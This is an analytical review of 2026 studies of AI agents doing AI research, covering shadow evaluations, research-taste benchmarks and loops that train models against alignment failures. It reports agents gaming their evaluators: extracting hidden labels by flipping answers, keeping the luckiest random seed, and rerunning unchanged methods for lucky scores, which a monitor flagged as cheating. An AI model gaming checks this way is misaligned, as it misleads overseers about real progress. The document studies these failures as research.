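A different researcher operated each version, so the researchers' skill may explain some of the differences. In both versions, the written predictions and the choice of score already reflected the researcher's priorities. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured what stored judgement adds to a loop that a thoughtful person has already designed, and a carelessly designed loop might gain more.

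### Research questions without a score

All of these loops had a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions without such a number. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and GPUs for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed what the agents had written. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

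The reviewers rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including repairing broken machines and running hundreds of experiments, and their early ideas resembled the authors' own. But they dropped those ideas after small tests on weak data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

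The agents also failed to use good criticism. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including one that used the same model as the agents and saw only the finished paper. That reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but the experiments needed replacing. When a more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

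This is weak evidence about agents in general, because it covers only two papers. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of them had similar problems. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question differently. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI, which could influence how they conduct such research. They invited collaborators with other views and published the reviews.

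Nobody tried steering the research either. People fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but they never told an agent that it had given up on an idea too soon. If an expert spent, say, ten minutes a day giving such advice, a new version of the study would show whether the agents lacked only direction or something more.

### Can a model choose the direction?

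Amazon's critic suggests that a model can sometimes redirect a search. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests the underlying judgement more directly. Ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals that a model had written, and models then tried to pick the proposal a researcher had preferred from each of 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would be right on 77%.

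Even 60% may overstate the models' ability. With 92 pairs, a score from coin flips has a standard error of 5.2 points. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best of 19 coin-flippers would score about 60% on average. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which hints at some real ability. The other 18 models all scored within two standard deviations of chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

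Fable 5 was worse at choosing between proposals that answered the same question, which is the choice a loop usually has to make. It agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it agreed with them on only about four of the other 18 pairs. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

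The researchers had about six minutes to read and score each proposal and about four more to discuss it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A researcher's preference is also only a proxy for how well a project would turn out, and nobody carried out the proposals to check.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured outcomes in *TasteVal* and got a result much more favourable to models. They gave models and 24 human experts eight research problems, each with a score to improve. The model or expert designed the experiments, and the same coding agent carried them out for everyone, so programming skill made no difference. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the score of the best expert on each task with 2.3 times less compute, at about a thirtieth of the cost. With only eight tasks, the 95% confidence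 interval for the compute ratio runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

The two benchmarks are consistent with each other. In *TasteVal*, someone has already chosen the problem and the score, and the model sees the result of each experiment before it designs the next, while in *TASTE* it has to judge a plan without any results. So once a metric is in place, a model may be at least as good as an expert at deciding what to try. That fits Amazon's critic, which could see past scores. Amazon's agents never questioned whether coherence was the right thing to measure, and neither benchmark tests that skill.

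### When people steer badly

Human judgement is a noisy standard too. When Baig and colleagues first collected their researchers' preferences between proposals, different researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion alone did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements a researcher felt strongly confident about, and the 77% comes from pairs that the researcher had also scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. A person who redirects a loop on a mild preference may add little more than another random change.

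Impatience is a problem when successes are rare. In Karpathy's two-day run, about one change in 35 helped. At that rate, someone who abandons a direction after ten failures in a row would give up before seeing a single success three times out of four. Waiting is easy when an experiment takes five minutes, but Amazon's retrieval experiments cost hundreds of dollars each. Chandran and colleagues set their critic to judge progress over five experiments, after finding that three made it react to noise and eight wasted too much computing. A rule like this at least ensures that every idea gets the same number of experiments before it is judged, whereas a tired person may give up on some ideas sooner than others.

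People may also help in the wrong place if they misjudge where agents will fail. Before the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues asked collaborators who work on AI research and policy to predict the results. Nine of the 11 who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The agents solved every technical problem but one, and failed instead in their choice of experiments.

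Attachment to an idea is harder to detect, because the person who likes the idea is often the one who decides whether it worked. Kkanbu reproduced one researcher's preferences, and the approaches it favoured led to the most expensive failures in the robot study. The written predictions limited the damage. In the version without kkanbu, one change raised the score by 2.6 points, but the agent recorded it as a failure because it had predicted at least 3. A person steering a loop could do the same by writing down, before each change of direction, what result would show that the change was a mistake.

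## When has a loop improved models with little steering?

One clear counterexample would disprove the strong form of the claim, that improving a model always takes more human direction than coding to a goal. Karpathy's two-day run is a weak candidate because text prediction has an unusually clean metric. In four other 2026 projects, agents improved models for days or weeks without anyone choosing their individual experiments. One of these projects tried to change how models behave, which is much harder to measure than text prediction.

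### Ten alignment failures

An alignment failure is behaviour that a model's developers don't want, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that tried to reduce ten such failures in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Anthropic points out that researchers had already built benchmarks and automated audits for such failures.

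For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked side by side for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train the model with it. A separate evaluator then scored the model on three to five benchmarks without showing the agent any of the questions. The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

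share closed = (trained score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A rise from 60% to 90% closes 75% of the gap to 100%. The loop's metric is the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Uneven progress makes it lower than the ordinary average. Shares of 90%, 90% and 10% have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%, and one benchmark with no improvement makes the metric zero.

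The best methods scored between 26%, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking. Chen and colleagues then tested whether the gains were real. On a held-out benchmark, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also audited the models with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations that might provoke the failure and talks to the model being tested for up to five turns. A judge model then scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every audit.

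The audits also suggest that climbing from the middle of the leaderboard to the top achieved little. On prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in a document it is reading, the untrained model scored 8.7 (lower is safer). A method from the middle of the leaderboard reduced the score to 2.5, and the winner reduced it to 2.1. On deception, the middle method scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so they can't tell whether the benefit stops at the middle of the leaderboard or grows slowly after it.

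### What the ability check let through

A model can appear safer because it has lost the ability to do anything useful. The evaluator therefore also gave each model 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 tests of following exact instructions. It rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for any of these scores lay entirely below the original model's interval. With so few questions, a score had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points for the method to be rejected.

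Instruction-following got worse in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check rules out a collapse but can't show that ability is unchanged.

A paired comparison would have made the check stricter without extra questions. If the original and trained models got different results on a quarter of the 200 instruction tests, the difference would have a standard error of 3.5 points, and a fall of 7 points would be statistically significant. At least five of the ten winners would then have failed the check. The loop's rule doesn't penalize a loss that the check allows, so the people who set the check also decided how much ability the agents could sacrifice.

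### The agents against 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, and gave them up to eight hours for each idea. The recruits wrote 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues accept. The agents tested about 150 methods for most failures and could see which benchmark was lowering a score. The researchers submitted a written proposal and could not revise it after a test. A good idea that left one benchmark unchanged scored zero because of the geometric mean. The best of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be too high. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method used the same central technique, training the model to give the same answer under pressure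 as without it.

A second experiment tested steering more directly by comparing 30 runs that began with a human idea and instructions to develop it with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Chen and colleagues also ran seven teams on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, with each of a team's five agents starting from a different human idea. These teams searched more widely at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and they finished no higher than teams without human ideas.

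This is good evidence that starting from a human's idea adds little once somebody has chosen the metric. It doesn't show what an expert could add by reading the results halfway through and redirecting the search.

In a final trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Using about 60 hours and 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. But the loop had optimised for that audit, so the two figures don't show that the models are almost equally safe in general.

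### Learning from a weaker teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gave agents the open research question of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main task, a model with 4 billion parameters learned to predict which of two chat answers people prefer, using error-prone labels from a model with half a billion.

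The metric is the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

Each term is an accuracy on the same test. If the teacher scores 60% and training on correct labels would bring the student to 80%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered three quarters of the gap.

According to Anthropic, two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

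The agents could request scores on the test data as often as they liked, so it was in practice a development set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Tests on other data are better evidence. Wen and colleagues changed only the settings of two of the agents' methods and applied them to two new tasks, judging mathematical answers and judging code. The best method worked on both tasks, but the other worked only on mathematics, because it relied on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was poor on code. When they tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was only 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

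The agents also found several ways to score well without solving the problem, none of which Wen and colleagues had predicted. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, so they didn't need the weak teacher. One agent trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation. Agents also extracted correct labels from the evaluator by changing their answer to one test question and checking whether the score rose.

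Limiting the number of submissions did little to stop this. An agent that already has a score needs only one more submission to learn one label, and the agents targeted the five questions they were least sure about. The trick therefore takes about six submissions, well under a limit of a hundred. Wen and colleagues found that a cap suppressed the hacks only when it was as tight as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and the same hacks appeared.

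Rounding the score, as Blum and Hardt's Ladder does, might work better against label extraction, because changing one answer usually wouldn't change the rounded score. Rounding wouldn't remove the shortcuts in the mathematics and coding data. Wen and colleagues avoided those by letting the agents optimise only on the chat data, which was harder to exploit.

### Several weeks on a 30-billion-parameter model

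Most of Anthropic's experiments used small models, so each test took little compute. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that spent several weeks post-training Nemotron, an Nvidia model with 30 billion parameters, to solve logic puzzles in a public competition. Post-training is the further training developers give a model after it has learned to predict text.

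In each of four rounds, eight agents worked on separate copies of the same starting recipe. Seven tried changes, and one reran the baseline to measure the noise. Another agent compared the results and wrote the search instructions for the next round.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development score | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Public leaderboard | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

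The final model came eighth out of about 4,000 entries, and the top entry scored 0.87. In the third round, the agents raised the development score sharply, largely by training on the kind of puzzle the model was worst at, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. The system then revised its instructions to ask for changes that might lower the development score while raising the leaderboard score, and the next round produced the best result.

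Shi and colleagues present this as the loop discovering that its own measure had become misleading. Amazon's book-recommendation agents never questioned their metric in this way. The Nemotron agents worked out what to change, but people had given them a second score and a permanent rule that the leaderboard took priority. People had also told them to use any gap between the two scores to judge how far to trust the development score.

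The leaderboard wasn't a held-out set either, because the system read it in every round. With about 30 candidates, picking lucky scores should have only a modest effect. But the last step gained only one point, and by the second round, variation between random seeds already made small gains hard to trust. The whole rise from 0.80 to 0.86 is more convincing than any one step, but it comes from a single campaign that nobody has repeated.

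### Training recipes and specialist agents

In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents three public training recipes to improve. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.7. Each had a specialism, such as model design or training data, and all of them read a shared log of earlier experiments. Once a run had started, no human chose an experiment, changed a score or repaired a failed trial.

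| Task | Experiments | Start | Best result | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf: predict text with a model of at most 16 MB (bits per byte) | 900 | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | 0.81% |
| NanoChat: train a small language model within a time limit (CORE) | 200 | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-10: learn to classify small photographs with 96% accuracy (seconds) | 97 | 26.36 | 25.15 | 4.59% |

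The NanoChat gain is too large to dismiss as noise, but its exact size depends on a single run of the starting recipe. An agent found and fixed a part of the model that was running slowly, and later agents used the time saved to train on more text. One of these increases in text accounts for just over half of the total gain. The score had reached 0.2241 by the 25th experiment, and the remaining 175 experiments added only 0.0003.

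Progress in Parameter Golf slowed similarly, with about 90% of the gain coming in the first 200 experiments. Two of the last accepted steps lowered the score by 0.000005 and 0.000036, and it would take many repeated runs to tell changes that small from luck. Noise affects the CIFAR-10 result less because the evaluator trained every candidate ten times.

Ning and colleagues also tested how much the shared log mattered. In 200 Parameter Golf experiments, agents with the log found 16 improvements, compared with 3 for agents without it. The difference is large, though each setup was run only once. The agents without the log also kept exceeding the evaluation time limit, because they couldn't see that earlier experiments had failed for the same reason.

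### What the four projects had in common

| | Weak-to-strong training | Ten alignment failures | 30-billion-parameter model | Training recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one test | Up to two hours per training run | About 30 minutes on one GPU, plus evaluation | Hours or days on a cluster | From about 4 minutes on one GPU to 90 minutes on eight |
| Main risk from noise | Unlimited submissions and lucky seeds | The best of about 150 scores | Seed noise as large as small gains | Very small late gains, and one NanoChat baseline run |
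| Check beyond the loop's own score | Two new tasks and a production trial | Hidden benchmark, audits and larger models | None | None |
| Human preparation | Built the datasets and removed known shortcuts | Chose and checked the benchmarks, models and limits | Built a working training system and ranked the two scores | Fixed the evaluators, limits and specialist roles |

Cheap tests help, but these results show that they aren't essential. The Nemotron system improved its model with about 30 expensive candidates, partly because people had already made sure that the data, training code and cluster worked, so fewer candidates were wasted on errors.

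Some teams still keep a person in the loop when tests take a lot of computing. In *EvoTrainer* (2026), an agent diagnoses training problems and proposes changes on its own, but people approve every training run and confirm which version to keep. These approvals may add little if the agent chooses well, but refusing one run can save a great deal of computing.

### Where the steering went

People gave very little direction during the four searches. Time limits and rules about lack of progress determined when to stop, and automatic checks rejected many of the false gains. In the alignment study, a monitor read all 1,601 attempts afterwards and confirmed cheating in 39 of them. In 26 of those, the agent had rerun an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

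The evidence is mixed on whether agents do better when humans choose their directions. In Chen and colleagues' alignment study, human starting ideas made no difference. Wen and colleagues found that giving each of nine agents a different, loosely worded direction made the search faster and raised the final score. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches. But Wen and colleagues compared only one team of each kind, while Chen and colleagues compared seven of each and used a newer model. Chen and colleagues' result is therefore stronger evidence, at least for problems that already have a large literature for agents to read.

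People still did almost all the work of deciding what to measure. Before adding a benchmark to the alignment study, they read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's answers to check that it measured the intended behaviour. With at least four benchmarks for each of ten failures, that comes to roughly 2,000 questions and answers. They also chose models with room to improve and wrote the rules about which data the agents could use.

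These choices had large effects. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 69% on the one they normally held out. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. Anyone who had checked only the usual held-out benchmark would have concluded that the method worked in general.

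In another experiment, agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harm at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring version reached 48%, but it refused too many harmless requests and failed a check that people had set up in advance. The best version to pass scored 22%. Without the check, the loop would have reported more than twice the gain for a model that was less useful to ordinary users.

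Preparation can also include direction that a supervisor might otherwise give during the run. Ning and colleagues wrote in the model-design specialist's instructions that its past successes had come from structural changes, and that changing a single number usually produced only noise. Nobody had to intervene to give this advice, but somebody still had to learn it from earlier experiments.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in this kind of research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, supports this more broadly. It reports that systems improve themselves most where the check is most reliable, ranking formal proof checkers highest and a model's opinion of its own work lowest. It also distinguishes checking an answer from deciding which questions are worth checking,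 and a better verifier helps only with checking answers. Chen and colleagues face the same limit with rare or new alignment failures, because the agents have nothing to optimise until somebody notices the failure and builds a benchmark for it.

Doing the human part at the start can still save a lot of work. Once the benchmarks existed, the agents tried 1,601 methods, so each one took little human effort, and later projects can reuse the same checks. Serious coding evaluations also need preparation. Cognition's developers spent more than 40 hours on each FrontierCode task. The four projects are strong evidence against the idea that, while the agent works, improving a model always needs more supervision than coding does. They don't show whether it needs more human work in total, because none of them reports how many hours people spent on preparation and final checks.

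### Do better attempts make grading easier?

In all four loops, a program could calculate the score. More kinds of work may get such scores as models improve, since a task can look impossible to grade just because every attempt at it is bad.

In an informal test, twelve models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, each tried three times to reproduce an experiment from 2018. In that experiment, two programs argue over which digit a picture shows, and a judge has to decide after seeing only six of its pixels. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed if only complete successes count, which makes the ability seem to appear suddenly, but results on a list of 14 requirements had been improving since GPT-3.5. The earliest models' attempts contained almost nothing a test could grade, while later attempts could be ranked even when they were only partly right.

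Chen and colleagues' rules for choosing benchmarks support part of this argument. They excluded any benchmark on which the original model scored below 5%, since a score near zero may mean the model can't do the task at all. They also excluded any on which it scored above 90%, because that left too little room for improvement. A benchmark can therefore become useful as models improve and later stop being useful, and then somebody has to find or build a harder one.

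Good attempts can also be harder to compare than bad ones. Landesberg's judge model was much less accurate when two answers were close in quality. In the deception audits, Petri clearly separated the worst methods from the middle one, but not the middle one from the winner.

The debate experiment was also easier to grade than most open-ended work because a description of it had already been published. Anybody could have written the 14 requirements in 2018, before any model could meet them. Better attempts made the scores more informative, but they didn't help anyone decide what to require. With a goal like "make this model explain things better", deciding what to require is most of the difficulty. The agents in the shadow evaluations produced complete research papers, but it still took experts who had studied the same questions to identify the papers' flaws.

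For now, Wen and colleagues spend far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would need to invent them. They expect that in some research, agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce methods that people find hard to verify, so they suggest training agents to make their work easier to understand.
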